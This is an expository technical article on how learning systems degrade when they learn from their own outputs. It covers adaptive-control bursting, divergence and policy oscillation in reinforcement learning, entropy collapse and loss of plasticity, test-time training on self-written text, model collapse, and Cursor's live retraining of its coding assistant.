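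Engineers could avoid drift by training the network in advance and then freezing it. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, tested this with a simulated joint of a wearable robot. A conventional controller moved the joint gently while a network learned to correct the controller's remaining errors. The joint then had to follow much larger movements, with the network either frozen or still learning.

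The frozen network lost control in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, its average squared tracking error was 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the conventional controller alone. A network that kept learning had an error of 0.0044 with a limit on the size of its updates, and 19.3 with large, unlimited updates. A classical adaptive controller achieved 0.0062 in a separate comparison, so most of the improvement did not require a neural network.

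Lippi attributes the frozen network's failure to its own actions, which moved the joint into unfamiliar conditions. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the task changed as well. During training, the joint moved by only about 0.3 radians, where its stiffness was almost undetectable, and the network had no data on the larger movements that the new task required. The results show the danger of freezing a controller before it has been trained across its full working range. They don't test how safely a network can keep learning through a long quiet period, because the large movements continually supplied new information. Lippi acknowledges that holding a system steady deprives the network of the variation it needs to learn.

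Bursting is a condition-dependent failure. Under a given updating rule, it occurs when the system's signals vary too little, compared with the disturbances, to keep the estimates within the stable range.

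## Reinforcement learning: diverging estimates, switching policies and lost variety

An adaptive flight controller learns from errors it can measure at the next step, but a program that plays chess or walks a robot across a room may take hundreds of actions before it receives feedback on whether they worked. Reinforcement learning handles such delays by adjusting the program's behaviour to increase its total reward over time. The program's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the situation it faces at each step is a state. The policy determines which states the program visits, and therefore which data it learns from.

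Researchers have studied four ways reinforcement learning can fail. Estimates of future reward can grow without limit, the policy can switch back and forth, the program's choices can lose variety, and its neural network can lose the ability to learn.

### Estimates that feed on themselves

The value of a state is the total reward the program can expect from that state onwards. Many programs estimate it without waiting for the final result. They take the reward from one step, add the estimated value of the next state, and move the current state's estimate towards the sum. Correcting one estimate with another in this way is called bootstrapping. Programs usually multiply the next state's value by a discount slightly below 1 before adding it, so that later rewards count for less.

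Suppose a program estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w, where w is its only adjustable number. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and there is never any reward. Both true values are zero, so w should be zero too. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses an example with these transitions and a discount of 0.99. With a step size of 0.1, an update from state 1 gives

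$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.99\times 2w - w) = 1.098\,w$$

Each update increases w by 9.8%, so w grows about 11,500-fold in 100 updates if the program learns only from visits to state 1. The two estimates share w, so raising the estimate for state 1 towards its target also raises the target, by a larger amount.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, named the three conditions behind this failure the deadly triad: function approximation (several states share parameters), bootstrapping, and off-policy learning (the program evaluates one pattern of behaviour using data from another). In the two-state example, removing any one of them stops the growth.

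| Change | Effect in the example | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give each state its own number | State 1's estimate settles at 0.99 times state 2's | Impractical with very many states |
| Use the actual later rewards | w falls by 10% per update | Slower and noisier learning |
| Learn from states as the program visits them | w falls by 0.4% per step in state 2 | Old data are less useful |

Noise does not contribute to the growth, so collecting more of the same data would not help. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) states more generally that off-policy learning can behave poorly even when every update equals its average.

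Leemon Baird published the best-known counterexample in 1995. A standard version has seven states, no rewards and eight parameters. The program evaluates a policy that always moves to the seventh state, but its data cover all seven states equally. Each of the first six states has the value 2wᵢ + w₈, and the seventh has the value w₇ + 2w₈. If w₈ is 1 and the other parameters are 0, an update from any of the first six states raises w₈ by 0.98 times the step size, while an update from the seventh lowers it by only 0.04 times. The parameters eventually grow without limit, although setting them all to zero would give the correct values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the estimates in this example are linear, so the failure does not require a neural network.

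### Why learning from current behaviour helps

In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that bootstrapping with linear estimates converges when the data come from the policy that the program is evaluating. The reason is easiest to see with a single parameter and no rewards. Let x be the number that multiplies w in the current state, and x′ the number that multiplies it in the next state. With a discount of γ and a step size of α, the average change in w is

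$$\alpha\,w\,\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[x x'] - \mathbb{E}[x^2]\big)$$

The product xx′ is at most the average of x² and x′². If the program follows its policy for a long time, the states it leaves and the states it enters occur in the same proportions, so x² and x′² have the same average. The first term in the brackets is then at most γ times the second, and w shrinks. When the program learns only from state 1, x is always 1 and x′ is always 2, so the argument fails.

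In the two-state example, a program that learns from the states it visits passes through state 1 once and then stays in state 2. The first update, from state 1, raises w by 9.8%, and about 24 updates from state 2 cancel the increase.

The proof does not extend to neural networks, and *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case in which training diverges even with data from the current policy. But the triad does not always cause divergence. DeepMind's DQN program learned to play many Atari video games with all three parts of the triad, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out. DQN bootstrapped from a copy of its network that it updated only occasionally. In the two-state example, copying w once every 100 updates would reduce the growth over those 100 updates from 11,500-fold to about twofold. w would still grow without limit, but engineers would have more time to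 notice the problem.

### Policies that switch back and forth

The 1997 theorem assumes that the policy stays the same while the program evaluates it. In practice, programs use their estimates to choose actions, so the policy changes as the estimates do, and each change affects which states the program visits. Geoffrey Gordon observed in 1996 that a method called Sarsa can then switch between policies indefinitely, even though it learns from its own current behaviour. In 2001 he showed that the parameters of a basic version of Sarsa stay within a bounded region, so its estimates do not grow without limit. His result gives little information about how good the policies in that region are.

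*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) shows that they can be bad. In its examples, a program starts at A and can go left, through B and then D, or right, through C and then E. Going left earns 0 in total and going right earns 2. The program uses one estimate for both B and E, and another for both C and D.

In one version, the reward still to come is 0 at B, 1 at D, 2 at C and 3 at E. While the program goes left, it correctly learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth 1. Because C shares D's estimate, going right appears to be worth 1, so the program switches. It then correctly learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3. Because B shares E's estimate, going left appears to be worth 3, so the program switches back.

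After each evaluation, the program's predictions match its results, just as the mistaken shop owner's predictions matched the results at a price of 7. But the program's estimate for the path it didn't take is wrong. It changes that estimate as a side effect of learning about the path it took.

Young and Sutton get two other outcomes by changing the order of the rewards along each path while keeping the totals at 0 and 2.

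| Version | Apparent value of going right, learned while going left | Apparent value of going left, learned while going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 1 | 3 | Alternates forever |
| Two stable policies | −1 | −1 | Keeps whichever path it starts on |
| Worst case | −1 | 3 | Always ends up going left |

The worst case is more serious than the oscillation, because the program settles on the inferior path no matter which policy it starts with. It can represent the better policy and evaluate it without error, but it switches away from that policy as soon as it has evaluated it.

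Changing the policy gradually stops the oscillation but doesn't recover the lost reward. If the program goes right with probability ρ, the shared estimates average 3ρ for B and 1 + ρ for C. They are equal when ρ is one half, which leaves no reason to change the policy. The program then earns 1 on average, the same as one that alternates. Young and Sutton tested two gradual "actor–critic" methods, which learn a policy and a value estimate at the same time. Both settled on a mixed policy in the oscillating version and on the inferior path in the worst case.

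A larger neural network helped in their experiments. A DQN program with four hidden units reached good performance in all three versions. With only two units, which were too few to distinguish all the states, it kept switching in the oscillating version, and in the worst case it settled on the inferior path in 23 of 30 runs and switched between paths in the other seven. The tasks are artificial, but a program working in the real world will also have far fewer parameters than it would need to represent every situation separately.

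Another remedy is to adjust the policy directly, using the total reward from complete attempts instead of estimated values. Young and Sutton explain that with this method, called REINFORCE, the best policy the program can represent is always a resting point. The program cannot cycle if its steps shrink at a suitable rate. It may still stop at a policy that small changes cannot improve but larger ones could, and the method needs more data because total rewards are noisy.

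### Language models whose answers become too similar

Developers use methods related to REINFORCE to train language models on mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks and scores them. Training then makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the better answers more likely. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the model's answers to the same problem.

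Entropy measures the variety of these choices. If the possible next tokens have probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens, 0.06 if one of the two has a probability of 99%, and zero if the model always chooses the same token.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without trying to preserve entropy. Entropy fell sharply and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

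They fitted the relation between entropy H and accuracy R with a simple formula:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The values of a and b depend on the model and the training data, and e^H is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.6, both invented values, accuracy is 40% when the model chooses between two such tokens. It cannot exceed 50%, which it reaches when the entropy is zero. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict the next 200. The typical error in final accuracy was 0.5 percentage points for mathematics and 1.9 for programming.

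The formula predicts well, but that does not prove that falling entropy limits accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither controlled the other. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may not be universal, because studies with other models or data sources have found different patterns.

### How training reduces variety

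Suppose a model starts its solutions with method A 80% of the time and method B 20% of the time. A leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and B 50%. The average success rate is 58%, so A's advantage is 0.02 and B's is −0.08. Training makes A more common, and entropy falls. If B succeeded 70% of the time instead, training would make B more common, and entropy would rise at first.

Cui and colleagues derive a general version of this rule for a simplified model in which every token has its own adjustable score:

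$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln p(a),\; p(a)\,A(a)\big)$$

Here η is the step size, p(a) is the probability of token a, and A(a) is its advantage. The covariance measures whether likely tokens also tend to have high advantages. When they do, entropy falls. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely resembled that of the fall in entropy. The covariance was higher on easy problems, where the model's most probable answers were more reliably correct.

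This becomes a feedback loop because the model trains on its own answers. *ENVS* (2026) notes that each update samples from a policy that the previous update has narrowed. If B has a probability of 20%, a set of eight answers has an 83% chance of including it. At 1%, the chance is 8%. The model would then rarely discover that B works better on harder problems, much as a greedy seller stops learning about prices it no longer charges. If A is better on every problem, however, the model should concentrate on A, so low entropy alone does not show that training has failed.

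### Attempts to preserve variety

The traditional remedy is to add a reward for entropy, but Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model was no more accurate than the alternatives.

A tiny share of tokens accounts for much of the problem. At the first training step of one model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues therefore propose two methods that leave most tokens alone. Clip-Cov excludes a few randomly chosen high-covariance tokens from each update. KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. Their reported average scores on mathematics tests were:

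| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (GRPO) | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The standard algorithm stops an update from pushing a token's probability up any further once it exceeds 1.2 times its original value. A token at 1% therefore gets no further push above 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Clip-Higher, an earlier method, raises this limit to 1.28 times the original value, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more.

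Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model must lose entropy to become more accurate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for entropy that applied only when entropy was below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on a difficult mathematics test kept rising and exceeded that of a model trained without the reward. This is strong evidence against treating the fitted curve as a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy, although it comes from one model.

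Higher entropy did not reliably accompany better performance either. During training, the rank correlation between entropy and average score ranged from −0.89 on a programming test to 0.63 on a test of following instructions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that several studies found lower entropy beneficial, and questions whether entropy directly causes good or bad performance. However, Jin and colleagues found that models whose entropy had collapsed further were more overconfident in their wrong answers.

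Whether entropy rises or falls depends on details of the training rule. Jin and colleagues found that entropy increased during training with Clip-Higher but collapsed with the standard limit. Making more updates from each batch of answers sped up both the increase and the collapse. *ENVS* therefore goes too far in claiming that this kind of training cannot increase entropy without an explicit reward for it. Jin and colleagues trace most of the collapse to tokens with positive advantages, and propose giving those tokens less weight. Training on less varied problems also made the collapse worse.

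Remedies can overshoot or backfire. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that methods for preventing collapse can cause an entropy explosion, in which random choices obscure the learning signal. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) finds that two methods that adjust advantages according to entropy speed up the collapse once entropy has started to fall. A practitioner's account, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes a run with Clip-Cov that made early gains before the model's answers got shorter. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated.

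Newer methods try to make entropy follow a chosen curve during training. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) introduces one such method, Entrocraft, which rejects some of the sampled answers to change the balance of advantages in the training data. Entrocraft performed better than earlier methods in the paper's tests, but developers still have to choose that curve. Cui and colleagues left open whether an ideal level of entropy exists.

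### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A neural network may stop learning well even when its training data are varied. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a long series of image tasks. In each task, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 training images. The researchers tested it on 200 new images, then trained it on another pair. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a network that kept its ability to learn should have done equally well on later tasks.

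Networks with well-chosen settings classified up to 88% of test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was close to or below that of a simple linear network. Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity. The network gets worse at learning new tasks, whereas forgetting means doing worse on old ones.

Another experiment separated loss of plasticity from the growing difficulty of the task. A network learned five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, training at each stage on all the classes so far. The researchers compared it at each stage with a network trained from scratch on the same images. Earlier training improved accuracy at first but reduced it after 40 classes. With all 100 classes, the continuously trained network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

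The only thing that differs between the network's first task and its thousandth is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompanied the decline:

- Some units always produced zero. Training cannot adjust the weights that feed such a unit, so it may stay inactive permanently. In a long series of handwriting tasks, up to 25% of units died.
- The average size of the weights grew, which can slow learning.
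- The remaining units became more alike, so they provided less distinct information.

These three changes do not fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced plasticity without noticeably worsening any of them. Later research has looked for deeper causes. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical study, cites a 2025 explanation that combines noise with the curvature of the loss function.

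Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. When they changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. With constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every attempt. Even with constant friction, the training data changed because the robot's behaviour changed.

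The robot experiments alone could not show whether the network had lost its ability to learn or the robot had stopped gathering useful data. In the image experiments, the researchers chose the images and the network's answers did not affect which ones came next, so poor data gathering could not explain the result. Loss of plasticity is therefore a problem of training neural networks for a long time on changing data, whether or not the network influences that data. Systems that learn from their own decisions are exposed to it because their data keep changing.

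The best remedy in these experiments was continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets a little-used unit to random weights. In the 100-class experiment, it reset about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates, and the network lost no plasticity. Penalising large weights also helped, but did not fully solve the problem in the handwriting tasks. Adam, the default optimiser in most reinforcement learning programs, made the loss of plasticity much worse with its usual settings.

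Changing the network can also help. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that DQN and a successor, Rainbow, lost plasticity, and that using a different type of unit reduced the loss. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that purely linear networks keep their plasticity even with many layers. But such networks can represent only straight-line relationships, so the paper looks for nonlinear networks that learn in a similar way.

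All four failures depend on the learning rule, because in each case a different rule avoided the failure in the same setting. These alternative rules often made learning noisier or added hyperparameters to tune.

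## A language model trained on text it has just written

A language model that learns from its own text has no outside check like the scores used in reinforcement learning. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) measured how much damage this does and ran controls to find the cause.

An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed while people use it. The model can use recent text through a mechanism called attention, but only up to a certain length. Test-time training works around this limit by adjusting some of the weights as the model processes a text, so that they retain information from earlier passages. If the model is also writing the text, each adjustment changes what it writes next, and therefore what it learns from next.

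In the main experiment, each stream had 128 chunks of 1,024 tokens. The first eight chunks came from a real book. The model then wrote 105 chunks and updated its weights after each one. The other 15 chunks were tests, in which the researchers paused the stream and measured how well the model predicted a later passage of the same book. After each test they restored the model's previous state, so the test passage could not affect the rest of the stream.

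The prediction error for a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. Each additional nat means the probability is about 2.7 times smaller.

Luo and colleagues compared this model with a control that also wrote and read its own text but discarded the updates from it. If L is the average error on human text, the harm is

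$$H=(L_{\text{last}}-L_{\text{first}})_{\text{updates kept}}-(L_{\text{last}}-L_{\text{first}})_{\text{updates discarded}}$$

For a model with 125 million parameters, the error rose from 3.35 to 6.39 nats with the updates and to 3.38 without them, a harm of 3.01 nats. By the end, the typical probability of the correct token was about 1 in 600 with the updates and 1 in 30 without them. The harm was 6.00 nats for a model with 760 million parameters and 0.40 for one with 3 billion. All three harms are averages over six books with five random seeds each, and all are statistically distinguishable from zero. They do not show how harm depends on size, because the two larger models also had different training histories.

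The damage took time to appear. Over the first eight self-written chunks, the model that kept its updates did about as well as the control, so a short trial would have missed the problem.

### Three controls

In one control, the model learned from text written by a frozen copy of the original model instead of from its own text. The harm fell by more than 98% at both model sizes, to 0.05 nats at 125 million parameters and 0.07 at 760 million, so machine-written text was not very harmful in itself. The amount of learning did not explain the damage either. In a separate set of runs with eight books, the weights of the model with the frozen generator moved about 60% further from their starting point than those of the model that learned from its own text. The weights of a model that learned from real text moved further still, and its predictions improved.

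The frozen generator's text also stayed varied, whereas the self-taught model's text became almost entirely repetitive. To separate the effects of reading bad text and learning from it, the researchers recorded a degraded stream and gave it to a model that had adapted to different books. At 125 million parameters, reading the recording without learning added 1.61 nats of error, because the bad text was still in the model's attention. Reading and learning together added 3.87 nats, so the updates accounted for the other 2.27. At 3 billion parameters, learning from a recording added 0.19 nats beyond reading it.

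In the last control, Luo and colleagues isolated the effect of a single update. They copied the 125-million-parameter model partway through a stream, gave both copies the same generated chunk, and kept the update in only one. The table shows how keeping the update changed the error.

| Generated text the model had learned from before | Error on the chunk itself | Error on the next real passage |
|---|---|---|
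| Its own | −0.0354 | +0.0381 |
| A frozen copy's | −0.1449 | +0.0018 |
| None | −0.1374 | +0.0045 |

In every case, the update made the model better at predicting the chunk it had just learned from and slightly worse at predicting real text. For the self-taught model, the increase in loss on real text from one update grew from 0.006 nats at the first generated chunk to 0.113 at the 97th. In this runaway, learning from bad text makes the model write worse text and makes later updates more harmful.

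But most streams did not run away. In another replay test, using recordings of 24 streams, learning from a late passage raised the loss by an average of 0.75 nats, but the median increase was only 0.006. The increase exceeded 0.5 nats in 12 of the 72 late comparisons, all from the same four streams.

### Step size and outside text

Models that were not designed for test-time training can also fail this way. Luo and colleagues also updated some of the existing weights of Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, with the standard optimiser Adam. At a learning rate of 0.0001, learning from its own text caused 1.23 nats of harm. At 0.00001, there was no clear harm (0.03 nats, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.12). Learning from real text improved the model's predictions at both rates, by 0.17 nats at the higher rate and 0.14 at the lower.

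A lower learning rate may only postpone the damage, since these streams ended after 128 chunks. Smaller updates were also less effective for the 125-million-parameter model, where cutting each update to a sixteenth of its normal size left about a third of the harm and removed more than half of the benefit of learning from real text.

Regular interruptions by real text worked better. In another set of eight books, the researchers replaced some of the 105 self-written chunks with real ones:

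| Real chunks | Placement | Longest run of self-written chunks | Harm (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 105 | 1.19 |
| 5 | Even | 17 | 1.03 |
| 11 | Even | 8 | 0.44 |
| 21 | Even | 4 | 0.08 |
| 33 | Even | 3 | 0.07 |
| 33 | Grouped | 12 | 0.72 |

Eleven evenly spaced chunks of real text helped more than 33 grouped ones. The total share of real text therefore matters less if the model still goes a long time without any.

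### Agents that learn from their own actions

WebShop is a simulated online shop in which a program must find a product that matches a request. Luo and colleagues let a version of Qwen3-4B learn from its own actions over 900 shopping tasks, then tested it on 150. It exactly met the request in 10.5% of the tests, compared with 16.0% for the original model. When a frozen copy chose the actions during training, the trained model reached 18.0%.

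But the average score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.33 for the original model to 0.44 for the self-taught one. An operator who monitored only that score would have concluded that the agent was improving.

In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, a much larger model, with 27 billion parameters, also failed. At each of two update sizes, two of the three self-taught runs completed none of the 134 tasks in unfamiliar settings, while the original model completed 87% of them.

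### Testing an update before keeping it

Luo and colleagues propose a remedy called Settlement. It applies each update to a temporary copy of the weights and compares the copy with the current model on real text that was not used to compute the update. It keeps the update only if the error on that text does not rise.

On mostly self-written streams, Settlement accepted 22 of 936 updates at 125 million parameters and 18 of 312 at 760 million. Because it discarded nearly all of these updates, its final errors were, as expected, within 0.07 nats of a model that discarded every such update. Settlement's advantage is that it still allows useful learning. On a stream of real text, it accepted 89 of 113 updates and improved prediction by 0.05 nats compared with no learning.

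The test must cover the combination of updates that the model will use. In one experiment, the researchers tested each real-text update separately on the same starting weights. All 113 passed, but applying them together left the error 1.09 nats higher than with no updates. Settlement avoids this by testing each update on top of those already accepted.

Labelling text by its source and discarding updates from self-written text is simpler than Settlement and worked slightly better when the labels were correct. Settlement was clearly better when at least 39% of the labels were wrong. Labels don't help an agent that learns only from its own actions, because every update has the same label. In WebShop, Settlement used the shopping score to test batches of updates, accepted 10 of 180 and reached 18.5% exact success. That figure may be too high, because the tasks used to choose updates could overlap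 with those in the final test.

Other remedies preserved less learning or removed less harm. Resetting the weights every eight chunks removed 94% of the harm but kept only 44% of the benefit from real text. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) proposes that agents learn less from phrases that appeared in earlier updates. When Luo and colleagues tested a weighting of this kind, 54% of the harm remained.

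The language experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters and at most sixteen books per comparison. They are strong evidence about what caused the damage in these models, but they don't show how often it would occur in a commercial system.

### Outputs mistaken for evidence

A model's own choices can also make its predictions wrong, even when its weights don't change. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, and a model learns to predict the expert's choices and their results. If the model then has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because the chosen box always held the prize in its training data, but the true chance is 50%.

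Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. It is a pure case of confusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. Someone watching the expert should use Bayes' rule in the form

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The factor P(a | θ) belongs there because the expert's choice depended on θ. A model that chose without access to θ should leave this factor out and learn only from the result.

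When a model mistakes its own choice for an expert's, the mistake can outweigh contrary evidence. Suppose an expert plays five slot machines, choosing the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A model that imitates the expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the model counts its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds of machine 3 against any other machine by six, while the loss divides them by only three. The probability rises to 33%, and the model becomes more likely to choose machine 3 again.

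Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of this kind, each lasting 20 rounds. In one, the model chose the same wrong machine 19 times and won only five times. In another, it mostly chose a different wrong machine. When the model treated its choices correctly, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Delusions do not arise if the model can see everything that guided the expert, and they matter little if later observations soon reveal what the model could not see. Otherwise, training has to teach the model the difference between its own actions and the expert's. In the proposed method, the model acts, and the expert then says what they would have done in the same situation. Recordings don't show what the expert would have done in situations that the model created, and Ortega and colleagues left training from recordings alone as an open problem.

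They also warn that a model retrained on a large amount of its own text will only confirm its biases. The frozen-generator control suggests that this warning needs qualifying, because learning from the frozen copy's text did little harm even though that text also contained no new information about the world. In those experiments, serious damage occurred only when the updated model wrote the text it learned from next.

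### Collapse across generations

The same loop runs more slowly when one model's output becomes training data for the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting decline "model collapse". Models first lose rare content, then converge to a distribution that is very different from the original and often has much less variety.

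Sampling alone can make a model lose words. If a word makes up one in 1,000 tokens, a training set of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that exactly matches a training set without the word will never produce it, so the word cannot return in later generations. If each generation learns only from a fixed-size sample of the previous generation's output, eventually only one word remains.

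Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on encyclopedia text, then fine-tuned each later generation on the output of the one before. Performance on the original text declined when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when they kept 10% of it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the decline levelled off in an earlier version of the experiment, even without original data. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average error in nats, settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The average error therefore rose by about 0.1 to 0.4 nats, which left the model far from useless.

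In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that collapse comes from discarding old data. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, the error rose. When they added the output to a growing pool that included the original stories, the error stayed the same or fell.

A simplified version of their mathematical argument uses people's heights. Suppose heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the first generation estimates the average from 100 real measurements. Each later generation produces artificial measurements centred on the latest estimate, with the same standard deviation, and estimates the average again. The typical error depends on which data it uses:

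| Data used by each generation | Generation 1 | Generation 100 | Generation 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 100 measurements only | 1 cm | 10 cm | 100 cm |
| Latest batch only, growing by 100 each time | 1 cm | 2.3 cm | 3.1 cm |
| All measurements so far | 1 cm | 1.3 cm | 1.3 cm |

When each new batch is added to the earlier data, batch number i makes up 1/i of the pool as it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each batch instead replaces the earlier data, the additions are 1/i even with growing batches, and their sum has no limit. A larger synthetic dataset therefore slows the decline but is no substitute for the original data.

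Accumulation does not make artificial data as good as real data, though. By generation 100, the pool contains 10,000 measurements and the typical error is 1.3 cm. It would be 0.1 cm if all the measurements were real. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests with a face-image generator, the error still rose slowly with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

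Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation study, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped increasing.

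Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions unrealistically assume developers delete all their earlier data. They consider the loss of rare content a more serious threat. That loss could matter most to people whose language or circumstances seldom appear in the data.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still describes collapse as inevitable without real data and says that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. The first claim is compatible with the accumulation results, which depend on keeping the original data. Whether a small share is enough depends on how collapse is defined. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, but also accepts that careful accumulation can avoid catastrophe.

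Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, analyse how collapse depends on where each model's data come from in networks of models that train on one another's output. Error stays under control if every model learns, directly or through other models, from a stable source, meaning either natural data or a model that no longer updates. A model that learns only from its own output collapses. So does a second model that trains on the first one's output, even if the second also trains on data from a stable source. The theory fits the frozen-generator result, since a frozen model is a stable source. It also agrees with earlier work on single models, in which collapse depends on how much natural data the model receives.

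*Language Generation with Replay* (2026) finds that the effect of a generator's past outputs can also depend on the goal. In its mathematical setting, these outputs do no harm under the strictest standard of successful generation, but they can make success impossible under two weaker standards that would otherwise be achievable. No 2026 result overturns the accumulation study's central finding that keeping the original data can limit the error. Whether the remaining loss is acceptable depends on how much a developer needs rare content and continued improvement from more data.

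Training on its own text damages a language model only under some conditions. The same updating rule can do little measurable harm when its steps are small enough or when the model receives outside text often enough.

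## Language-model products trained on their users' reactions

Users' reactions can provide an outside check on a language model that its own text can't, such as when a programmer deletes the model's code or a reader clicks a thumbs-down button. But this feedback is incomplete, and a company must convert it into a reward before training on it. If the reward misrepresents what users need, more training can make the product worse.

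### Retraining a coding assistant every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with an assistant called Composer, which reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer on live use and can release a new version about every five hours.

In each cycle, the editor records how users respond to the current version of the model. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, adjusts all of the model's weights, and tests the new version. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases it to users and the next cycle begins. Cursor also trains its models in simulated coding sessions, but Jackson and colleagues explain that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer.

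Cursor had already used live training for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore gets a higher reward on average by showing nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. This is deliberate, because unwanted suggestions distract programmers. According to Jain, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the acceptance rate rose mostly because the model left out unwanted suggestions.

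The training method estimates how a small change in the model's parameters θ would change its average reward J:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π is the probability the model gives to that action, and R is the reward. The average is over the current model's actions, so reactions to an older version can give a misleading estimate. Cursor therefore releases new versions often. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

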